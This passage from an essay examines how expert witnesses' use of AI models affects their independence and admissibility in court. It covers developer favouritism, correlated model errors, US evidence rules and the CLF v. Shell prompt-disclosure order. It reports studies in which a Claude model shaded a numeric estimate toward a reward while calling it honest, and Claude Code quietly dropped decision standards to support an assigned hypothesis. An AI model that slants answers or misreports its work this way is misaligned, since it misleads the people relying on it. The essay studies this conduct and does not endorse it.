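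The clearest evidence of such a slant is that some models favour their own developers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated its own controversies, after allowing for differences between models and between stories. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favourable to it and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no significant favouritism.

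These effects are modest, and for all four companies the newest model was the least partial. The researchers couldn't tell whether newer models are fairer or had detected that they were being tested. They also couldn't tell whether any company had intended the bias. Betley and colleagues, using other questions, also found that Claude models favoured Anthropic, but in their results OpenAI's models mostly showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. In their experiment on job offers, most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of answers. The exception was Claude Fable 5, which mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic.

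Few expert witnesses give evidence about AI companies, as some did in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, so another result from Betley and colleagues may matter to more of them. They asked models for the most accurate estimate they could give of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that a good cause would receive a donation only if the estimate fell on a particular side of a threshold. In one run, where the donation required an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate step by step to 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Most of the models tested shifted their estimates to some degree. A model could possibly shade an estimate of what an injured child will need in the same way, although that task is very different from counting giraffe spots.

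Dr Hall could check for a slant by asking the model her question twice, once as the hospital's expert and once as the patient's. Different answers would give her a reason to be careful, but a single pair proves little because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The researchers needed many runs to find these biases, and an expert with one report to write will rarely run that many.

### When advice ought to change her mind

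A change of mind can improve an expert's judgment. Dr Hall reads journals and talks to colleagues so that she can correct her mistakes. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave the right answer 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time after seeing the model's answer. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on whether they or the AI went first. If a court accepted only experts whom no model had influenced, it would sometimes get worse opinions.

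But better accuracy doesn't make an opinion the expert's own. In the same trial, the model alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so if only accuracy mattered, the court wouldn't need the physician. The court hears Dr Hall partly because she can explain her opinion and a lawyer can test it. So it matters how the model changed her mind. The model steered her if she changed her opinion because she saw its number first, or because its list left out the contrary studies. If it instead led her to a study she had missed, and reading the study convinced her, she responded to a reason.

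One test of whether the expert's view is her own is whether she would still hold it after seeing how the model produced its suggestion and what the suggestion left out. Suppose she learns that the model's figure falls from 18 to 10 when the lawyer's letter is in the prompt. If she works through the studies again and still arrives at 16, the figure is hers, even if the model's suggestion first led her to it. If she can't explain why it should be 16 rather than 20, the figure probably isn't her own.

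To check whether an AI model has steered her, an expert has to do the work again, not just say that she stands by her view. The people whom Williams-Ceci's team told about the bias afterwards did not return to their earlier opinions. This is weak evidence that good arguments had persuaded them, because they learned only that the suggestions were one-sided and did not read the arguments on the other side. People also easily think of reasons for a view they already hold, so an expert may be sincere but mistaken when she says she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

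The test also shows only whether the opinion is hers, not whether it is correct. A biased list can lead to a true conclusion, and an expert who drops a view merely because a model suggested it is also failing to respond to reasons. The hardest part of the test is seeing what the model left out. The hospital's expert who read eight real studies and missed three could not have taken the test alone, because nothing on the screen showed that the three existed.

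## Does consulting the same AI models make experts think alike?

The patient in Dr Hall's case also has an expert, who may well ask the same model the same questions. If the model's figure of 10 percentage points is too low, both experts will probably move towards it, and neither will find the other's figure odd. Even if the model makes each expert more accurate, it can make a group of experts less reliable by making their mistakes more alike.

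### What shared mistakes cost a group

Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity and we average their answers. Let v be the variance of each expert's error. If the experts don't tend to guess high or low, v is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all miss by the same amount in the same direction.

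To get the variance of the average, we add the n experts' own variances to the overlap between their errors, which is rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and divide the total by n²:

variance of the average = (nv + n(n − 1)rv) ÷ n² = v(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

A group with shared errors is only as accurate as a smaller group without them. The size of that smaller group is the effective number of experts:

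effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose ten accountants each estimate a company's losses in thousands of pounds. When they work alone, their errors are independent and have a variance of 100, so each accountant is typically out by about £10,000. The average of their estimates has a variance of 10 and is typically out by about £3,200. Then all ten start using the same AI model, which cuts each accountant's variance to 36, a typical error of £6,000, but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The average now has a variance of 36 × (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 19.8, so its typical error rises to nearly £4,500 even though each accountant is more accurate.

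| | Each expert's variance | Correlation | Variance of the average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts working alone | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten using the same model | 36 | 0.5 | 19.8 | 1.8 |
| Ten using it, with mistakes less alike | 36 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Two experts working alone | 100 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Two using the same model | 36 | 0.5 | 27 | 1.3 |

With these figures, the panel of ten gains from the model if the correlation stays below about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the model helps groups of four or fewer accountants and hurts larger ones. Adding more accountants who use it barely helps, because the variance of the average can never fall below rv, which is 18 at this correlation. If all we want is a good average, sharing a model is therefore more dangerous for a whole profession than for the two experts in a typical trial.

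The correlation depends on how far the experts follow the model and how good it is. Suppose the accountants each move 40% of the way from their own estimate to the model's, as Dr Hall did. Each keeps 60% of their own error and takes on 40% of the model's, which is the same for everyone. If the model is only as accurate as a single accountant, each accountant's variance falls from 100 to 52, but the variance of the average rises from 10 to 19.6. If the model's variance is 25, the variance of the average falls to 7.6. So a model has to be a good deal better than one expert before it improves the average of ten who all consult it. This calculation slightly overstates the model's benefit because it assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the accountants' own.

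### Do different models make different mistakes?

If Dr Hall used one company's model and the patient's expert used another's, they would gain less independence than they might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

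Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, which of two answers to a prompt was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made it much more independent by this measure, because the two kinds had few mistakes in common. But the measure doesn't account for how accurate the judges are, and the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the original three.

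Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula on nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, while Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of those sentences are ambiguous, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models chose a less common reading.

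Experts may share mistakes just because some questions are hard. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested models on the card game Hanabi, in which players must work out how their teammates interpret hints. GPT-5.4-mini misjudged a teammate 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. But the chance that three copies of the same model all misjudged the same teammate differed much less, at 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5, and three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to about 1.1 independent players. Beaumaster and Schrater attribute most of this overlap to difficult cases and some to errors specific to each of the more accurate models.

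By contrast, Kohli found that difficulty explained little, as did Hossain and colleagues. The studies may disagree because they measured difficulty differently. Kohli counted a question as hard if people disagreed about it, and Hossain and colleagues if weaker models got it wrong, while Beaumaster and Schrater inferred difficulty from the results of the models they were testing. All three results would make sense if the leading models do poorly on the same questions, and these are often not the ones people find hard. Experts would then have little warning of when to distrust the model.

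People's errors overlap too, so zero overlap is the wrong baseline. Beaumaster and Schrater also looked at a forecasting tournament, where three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams. The organisers may not have assigned teams at random, so teammates may have been alike to begin with. But if the result holds more widely, it is less worrying for doctors to have learned from the same textbooks than to have just read the same answer.

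### Does the sameness reach the people who ask?

The first studies of this question were about writing, and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. People who used ChatGPT wrote more creative stories, but their stories were more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Other studies found a similar loss of variety in collaborative writing and in brainstorming. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) points out that essays can become alike in their phrasing or in their claims and examples. Only the second kind of similarity should trouble a court, since it does no harm if two surgeons use the same phrases.

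Later work looked at the models themselves. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reported that 25 models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). About 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest compared time to a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and many other things. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried.

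Their more important objection is that the original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers about time will look similar by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared them with pairs of answers that were about the same thing but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also passed the original paper's main threshold for similarity. Some excess similarity remained, but nobody had collected people's answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether the models were more alike than people would have been. Changing the prompt also made the answers more varied. Studies of experts will need a comparison group too, because ten radiologists who answer the same question about the same scan will sound alike even if none has used AI.

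A model can even add variety. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), generic AI agents choosing on people's behalf made more varied choices than the people did themselves. Agents tailored to a particular person reduced variety on one of two measures of variety and left the other unchanged.

Conlon and Schwardmann came closer to testing whether advice makes people agree. Each participant faced ten of 30 economic decisions, such as estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market or sharing a prize between a winner and a loser. For some decisions, they first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes. In 25 of the 30 tasks, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after chatting, although the effect was clear in only about ten. Most of the researchers who predicted the average result expected chatting to push people further apart, and only 10% expected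 people to come together as much as they did. The survey drew the researchers' attention to sycophancy before asking for a prediction, which probably made some of them more pessimistic.

This is evidence that a model can bring opposing opinions together, but not that it makes people share mistakes. On the tasks with a right answer, participants who chatted became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, so part of the movement was towards the truth. A court should welcome agreement between two experts if they agree because both have learned something. The experiment also measured the gap between two groups' averages, so people within each group may have remained as different from each other as before.

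The only direct test of whether a community has absorbed the models' errors found no evidence that it had. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation comes from the measure itself, since two forecasters who always said 50% would have identical errors. Spiro then took 179 questions that had been open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT launched. The community's predictions moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than expected if forecasters were simply getting closer to the truth. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from late 2022 with forecasts from early 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for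 long, and Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy models that were less accurate than they were.

People may also keep thinking differently because they are reluctant to change their answers when an AI disagrees. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including diagnoses by dermatologists. People accepted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong suggestions often misled the radiologists, though they had first come to trust the AI after a run of correct suggestions.

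Berger and colleagues compared giving people the AI's advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person settled any disagreement. Judging separately did better in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people working alone tend to make some of the same mistakes as the AI. Still, people and AI make enough different mistakes for a mixed panel to do well. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that when the correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list, an individual physician still named it in 30 to 38% of cases. Physicians who have already read the model's list may be less likely to think of a correct diagnosis that isn't on it.

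### Forty AI analyses of one question

Most of these studies concern short answers, but an expert witness may ask an AI agent to plan and carry out a whole analysis, such as estimating how much a merger raised prices. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether agents would all approach such work the same way. They chose a question that 73 research teams had already studied using identical data, which was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each, with no memory of earlier runs, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams.

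The agents' methods varied. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. No agent analysis exactly matched a human one in its choices. Two analyses by human teams typically had a similarity score of about 0.45, where 1 means identical choices, and Claude Code's analyses were about as varied. Codex's analyses were clearly more alike on this measure, with a typical score of 0.70, although Alizadeh and colleagues describe Codex as matching the humans' variety. Both agents also tended to restrict the countries they studied. Two runs of Claude Code and one of Codex included Eastern Europe, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

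The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones, and in all three groups more than half of the estimates were consistent with an effect of zero. The main difference between agents and humans was on an index that combined several policies, where both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction. Nobody knows the true effect, so the difference could come from an error the agents share or an error the humans share.

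The researchers then tried to bias the agents. In one version, they told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Its choice of methods changed, but its estimates and conclusions hardly did. In another version, they told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then concluded in 18 of 20 runs that the evidence supported the hypothesis, up from 2 of 20. The share of its estimates that were clearly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

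Claude Code more often reached its new verdict by setting no standards than by openly lowering them, which it rarely did. Twelve of its 20 plans had no rule for deciding whether the hypothesis had passed, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. Someone who checked only the numbers would have seen almost nothing wrong.

The agents worked alone and did not advise experts, so the experiment doesn't show what an expert would have done with their output. Twenty experts might each receive a different analysis from Claude Code, or they might all ask for the usual method and get much the same one. But the result suggests how opposing experts could share a model's errors without appearing to agree. If each told Claude Code to find support for their client, they might well come to court with opposite conclusions drawn from nearly the same estimates. Both reports would then contain any flaw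 in those estimates, while the lawyers argued about the conclusions.

### When both sides have asked the same model

The evidence that models share mistakes is much stronger than the evidence that people adopt those mistakes. No study reviewed here followed opposing experts through a real case. Still, it would be surprising if experts who let a model's figure influence their own took on none of its errors. Courts also depend on experts' independence in ways that an average doesn't capture.

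Judges seldom average experts' opinions, but they notice whether the experts agree. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer and each side's expert, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 32% of cases and are both wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose a shared model makes each of them right 90% of the time, but they make all their mistakes together. They never disagree, and they are both wrong in 10% of cases. Although each expert is wrong half as often, the court hears them agree on a wrong answer two and a half times as often. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 instead of 1, they are both wrong in 5.5% of cases, still more than the 4% when they worked alone.

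A mistake that both experts take from a model is likely to escape scrutiny, like the misprint in the toxicologists' handbook. English courts increase this risk because they often direct opposing experts to meet before trial and write down what they agree on, so that the trial can concentrate on the rest. If two experts disagree about whether a solvent made a worker ill but both accept a model's wrong figure for how quickly the solvent leaves the blood, that figure will probably go into the list of agreed facts.

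Cross-examination also becomes less effective. If the patient's expert has worked from the same list as the hospital's expert, he can't tell the patient's lawyer about the three missing studies, and a lawyer who prepares questions with the same model may not find them either.

Partisanship gives some protection against shared errors. A lawyer can tell a model to attack the other side's report, and it will usually produce objections, some of which may be good. Models tend to argue for whoever is asking, which is a problem when an expert wants a neutral opinion but useful here. This works best on points the two sides already dispute. It is less likely to lead either side to question a background figure that suits both clients, or to find a study that the model doesn't mention to either of them. Asking a second company's model may not help, because the leading models share many errors, and an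 expert who finds that several models agree may simply become more confident. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that unanimous advice from several AIs led people to rely on it too much.

The mathematics is least favourable when a court asks what a whole profession thinks. *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about a forerunner of the lie detector, required a scientific method to have gained "general acceptance" in its field before a court would admit evidence based on it. Some American states, including New York, still apply this test, and federal judges treat general acceptance as one sign of reliability under Rule 702. The test is based on the assumption that when many specialists accept a method, each has had a separate chance to find fault with it.

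If specialists' errors have a correlation of r, their effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, however many specialists there are. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand toxicologists are worth about five independent ones. A model could raise that correlation if specialists began to ask it which methods are sound instead of testing them. Its answer would partly repeat what the field had already written, so a judge who counted both the literature and the specialists would count some opinions twice. Spiro found a hint of this repetition. The models' forecasting errors followed much the same pattern across subjects as people's errors had before ChatGPT existed, though the comparison covered only five subjects.

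General acceptance of a method is probably harder to distort than a single expert's opinion, because it usually takes years and other laboratories can try the method on real samples. A faulty blood test will give wrong results whatever a model has said about it. The risk is greater for methods that nobody can check so directly, such as a way of valuing a start-up or judging whether a child's memory is reliable. For those methods, it matters when specialists accepted them. Specialists who accepted a method before late 2022 can't have got the idea from ChatGPT, but a judge has less reason to trust a newer consensus if most of the specialists first heard of the method from a chatbot.

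## Is an AI model like a lawyer, an assistant, a reference book or an instrument?

American federal courts have no separate rule for experts who consult AI models, so judges have to apply a rule made for something more familiar. The choice of rule matters because judges treat a lawyer's suggestion very differently from a figure in a textbook or a reading from a laboratory instrument.

Suppose Dr Hall's case is in a federal court, and her report for the hospital contains this paragraph:

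> The tumour was 20 mm wide in November. Tumours of this kind double in volume about every 80 days, so it doubled three times in the eight months after the March scan. In March it therefore had an eighth of its later volume and half its width, or 10 mm. In breast tissue as dense as this patient's, a careful radiologist could have missed it.

The growth rate makes a large difference. If the tumour took 240 days to double, it was already about 16 mm wide in March, and missing it would be harder to excuse.

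### One paragraph from five sources

If the hospital's lawyer wrote the paragraph, a judge applying Rule 26 would ask how far Dr Hall took part in preparing the report. The answer would depend largely on whether she had formed the opinion before the lawyer wrote it. The patient's lawyer could learn that the 80-day figure came from the hospital's lawyer, but would rarely see the draft.

Dr Hall would have more freedom if a junior colleague had written it. Experts may use assistants, who normally don't have to testify. Rule 703 of the rules of evidence also lets an expert rely on material that a court would not admit by itself, such as a colleague's notes, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on such material. The expert usually can't show this material to the jury, because a party could then use an expert to present evidence that the court would refuse.

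In *Dura Automotive v. CTS* (2002), the federal appeals court in Chicago limited this freedom. Dura wanted to prove that pollution from CTS's plant had reached a well field in Indiana. Its expert, a hydrogeologist, relied on computer models of the groundwater that colleagues at his firm had built, and he admitted he was not an expert in such models. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude him. Judge Richard Posner wrote that experts may use assistants, but that a scientist may not be the "mouthpiece" of a scientist in a different specialty. If the assistants exercise professional judgment that the expert can't assess, they may have to testify themselves.

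One of Posner's examples resembles Dr Hall's case. A chest surgeon could testify that a patient's lung cancer was too advanced for surgery, but not that a radiologist should have found it sooner, because the surgeon would only be repeating a radiologist's opinion. Dr Hall treats breast cancer, so she can probably vouch for the growth rate and the arithmetic. But the last sentence of her paragraph is about how radiologists read scans. If she took it from a colleague in radiology, the hospital should call that colleague as a witness.

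Quoting a textbook in court raises the problem of hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, but Rule 803(18) makes an exception for treatises and journals. A lawyer may read a passage to the jury if an expert relies on it or is questioned about it, and if an expert or the judge accepts the publication as a reliable authority. Dr Hall could support the 80-day figure this way. But no textbook discusses this patient's scan, and an expert can't assemble a whole report from other people's passages. Drug & Device Law mentions a California court that in 2023 excluded a report made up almost entirely of paragraphs copied from websites.

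If software attached to the scanner had produced the 10 mm estimate, the hospital could satisfy Rule 901, which deals with whether evidence is genuine, by describing the process and showing that it gives accurate results. That standard of proof is low, but Dr Hall would also have to satisfy Rule 702. In a case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a judge wrote that algorithms are not "omniscient, omnipotent, or infallible" and excluded an expert who had fed data into a set of algorithms and clicked "Go" without testing whether his model suited the facts.

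If the paragraph came from an AI model, Rule 702 would again apply. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, considers the rule to cover any AI a testifying expert uses to reach her conclusion. What Dr Hall would have to prove still depends on what the judge compares the model to. A judge who thinks of it as an assistant may only require her to show that she understood and checked its work. A judge who thinks of it as an instrument would want to know how often it is right on questions like this. If the judge compares it to a radiologist, the paragraph's last sentence is inadmissible, however carefully she checked the rest.

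The hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to a model. If a model is not a witness, a prosecutor's expert in a criminal trial might, oddly, be free to rely on a model's analysis but not on a colleague's. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert could not tell the jury what an absent analyst had reported about a drug test, because defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them. According to the committee, most lower courts that have considered the point now bar experts from even relying on such a report.

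### When no expert stands behind the output

The hospital might do without Dr Hall and have a paralegal type the question into a model, print the answer and present it to the jury. Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it may not apply to the printout. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

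Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version that the judiciary published for comment in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 when given by a witness. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft, which now refers to "artificial intelligence" and spells out Rule 702's requirements instead of citing that rule. The party offering the output would also have to notify the other side. Ordinarily it would need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as studies showing a low error rate. The accompanying note suggests checking whether anyone has validated the system in similar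 circumstances and whether the output can be reproduced.

The paralegal's printout would very likely fail. Researchers could test a model's judgment of missed tumours by comparing its answers with those of radiologists who look at old scans without knowing what happened next. But a party would need such a study of the particular model on this kind of question, and a general-purpose model's good results on medical exams would not replace it.

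An expert in name only is harder to deal with. If Dr Hall takes the stand and reads out the model's paragraph, the hospital has offered it with an expert witness, and Rule 707 as drafted would not apply. Rule 702 has the same basic requirements but doesn't expressly require anyone to explain how the AI works, so a party might find it easier to hire a doctor to adopt the output than to offer it openly. A judge could prevent this by following *Dura* and holding that a witness who can't defend an analysis is not an expert on it.

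The committee received 59 written comments by its deadline in February 2026. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) observed that, taken literally, the term would include a computer printout. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

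People also disagreed about whether the rule was needed. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported it because AI output often works like expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Justice Department told the committee the problem had not yet appeared in court, while a federal public defender said her colleagues were already seeing it. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but wanted more scrutiny when an AI tool searches the copy for patterns or infers who knows whom. The department and the defender both have a stake, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new requirements and defenders would benefit from them. But the defender's example is a good one, because a human analyst who drew the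 same inferences would have to satisfy Rule 702.

Even a reliable AI system can't be cross-examined. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question. The committee's draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume a machine is right. Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would exclude them from evidence unless an exception applied.

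Rule 707 is not in force at the end of 2026 and may never be. In May, the committee postponed seeking further comments on the revised draft until it had heard from technologists and litigators in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

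### How a model differs from a lawyer

A model that writes part of a report resembles a ghostwriting lawyer, but its slant is usually unknown and can affect every case in which an expert asks a similar question. A lawyer's slant is obvious, limited to one case and countered by the opposing lawyer. If a model tends to give growth rates that are too fast, it will favour hospitals over patients in many cases. In this respect it is more like a badly calibrated breath-test machine, which can give the same wrong reading in thousands of drink-driving cases.

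Lawyers also tend to know less medicine than the doctors they hire. Dr Hall would probably notice if the hospital's lawyer got a growth rate badly wrong. A model's help may draw on more knowledge of radiology than she has, which would make it more valuable to her and harder for her to check. A court loses little expertise by excluding lawyers' drafts, but it might lose some accurate analysis if it excluded everything a model had contributed to.

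Dr Hall can save her exchange with a model and rerun it several times without the lawyer's letter in the prompt, which is a clear advantage over consulting a lawyer. The reruns may tell her more about the model's first answer than a deposition of the lawyer would tell her about the lawyer's advice. A lawyer cannot forget the client and give the advice again, and draft protection hides most of a lawyer's messages to an expert from the other side. Dr Hall may not be able to repeat the test years later, because companies update and withdraw their models.

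Neither the lawyer nor the model usually faces cross-examination about the report, so Reeves's objection in the stallion case, that the jury could not question the person whose opinions it was hearing, applies to both. Someone could ask the model in court to explain the 80-day figure, but it would generate a new answer, which might not describe how it produced the figure originally. A judge can punish a lawyer who misleads the court, as the judge in *LeDoux* did, but when a model misleads an expert, the judge can act only against the people who relied on it.

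### Which comparison fits which use

When Dr Hall uses a model to search for studies, the model is most like a junior researcher. Once she has read the study behind the 80-day figure, she is relying on the study, and Rule 703 applies as it would if she had found it in a library. The comparison is weaker for the studies she never saw. She can ask a researcher where they looked and what they rejected, and the patient's lawyer could question that researcher under oath. A model's account of its search may be wrong, so she would do better to run a second search without the model.

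A model doing a calculation is like an instrument only if it reliably gives the same output for the same input, and Copilot did not in *Weber*. Many models can now write a short program to do the calculation. If Dr Hall keeps the program, both sides can inspect and run it, and it matters much less that a model wrote it. She could also check by hand that three doublings turn 10 mm into 20 mm.

When a model is used for drafting, it is most like the lawyer. It does no more than Dr K's lawyer did if it only puts Dr Hall's conclusion and reasons into sentences, but if it has to supply the reasons, it is acting as a ghostwriter.

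None of the comparisons fits well when the model forms the opinion, as it would if it supplied the sentence about what a careful radiologist could have missed. The closest is the specialist in *Dura*, because the model is doing work that calls for professional judgment. But a party that breaks the rule in *Dura* can often fix this by calling the specialist, and no one can call a model as a witness. The hospital could call a radiologist instead. If that radiologist had taken the sentence from the same model, the rule in *Dura* would not exclude it, because the subject would be within the radiologist's own field.

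## Should experts have to disclose how they used AI?

A judge can't choose between these comparisons without knowing whether an expert used an AI model, and what for. So far the other side has mostly found out through a false citation, an odd-looking attachment or a frank answer under oath. If experts had a duty to disclose, finding out would depend less on luck. The fullest American ruling on whether they have such a duty concerns a historian whose assistant used a model to choose which documents she read.

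### The historian's missing prompts

In 2021, the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued the operators of a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, alleging that they had failed to prepare it for floods and severe storms. The case is known as both *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* and *v. Equilon*. Shell Oil itself left the case in February 2025, but Equilon, which trades as Shell Oil Products US, remains a defendant (Donovan, 2026, *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling*). Most lawyers who write about the case still call the defendants Shell.

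CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to say what Shell had known about the risks and when. Much of the evidence was in the many documents Shell had handed over. Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, loaded them onto a private Microsoft server and had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for those relevant to particular questions, such as sea-level rise. According to CLF, the model returned lists of document numbers. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", had read every document it picked out, and had put nothing written by AI in her report.

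The expert's report disclosed that she had used AI and gave some of the search terms (Mayer Brown, *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts*, 2026). Shell also wanted the prompts and the model's answers. It argued that without them it could not tell how the search had affected her opinions, or whether the model had given her misleading information (Clark, *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, 2026).

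On 18 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) describes the three objections he rejected. CLF said prompts were outside what one side may ask the other. Farrish replied that how Oreskes had narrowed the documents to a working set was part of her method, and an expert's method is open to questions. CLF also relied on an agreement between the parties to keep experts' "notes, drafts, or communications" private. Farrish thought such an agreement had to be "quite clear" to block relevant evidence, and it was not clear that a prompt was a note.

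CLF's third objection was that Oreskes had used only "search terms", which Shell already had. But Kaurov had written of "prompts" in a sworn declaration. Search terms and prompts are also different things, as Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026) explains. An ordinary search engine given the words "sea-level rise" looks for those words, while a language model needs an instruction, of which the search term is only one part. "List the documents that discuss sea-level rise" and "List the documents showing that the company knew the sea was rising" contain nearly the same search term, but a model given the second could leave out a memo in which an engineer doubted the forecasts.

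Farrish made no finding that any prompts had survived. He ordered CLF to produce them or swear that none existed, and warned that a false answer could bring penalties. CLF objected to the district judge, Vernon Oliver, who suspended the order in June while he considered the objection. In November he upheld the order in full and gave CLF until 18 December to comply.

Published accounts give different dates for his ruling. The heading of Minerva26's article lists 6 and 11 November as the dates he signed it, but the article's timeline gives 20 November. Donovan also gives 20 November, in an article posted that day. That date is very probably right, since the deadline falls exactly four weeks later.

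Oliver gave a second reason for the order, which may matter more than the first. Rule 26 requires an expert's report to state the basis for each opinion, and Oliver held that this basis included the prompts Oreskes's team used to decide which documents she would review. Prompts that are part of the basis belong in the report from the start, and an expert who leaves them out risks the penalties for an incomplete report even if nobody asks for them. If prompts were only part of an expert's method, the other side would have to ask for them.

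### Was the order fair?

CLF told the court that the prompts had only helped to "cull a large document universe" and that Oreskes had never considered them in forming her opinions. This is probably true, but it doesn't address the documents that the model filtered out. She could not consider those either, and the prompts are some of the best evidence of which documents they were likely to be.

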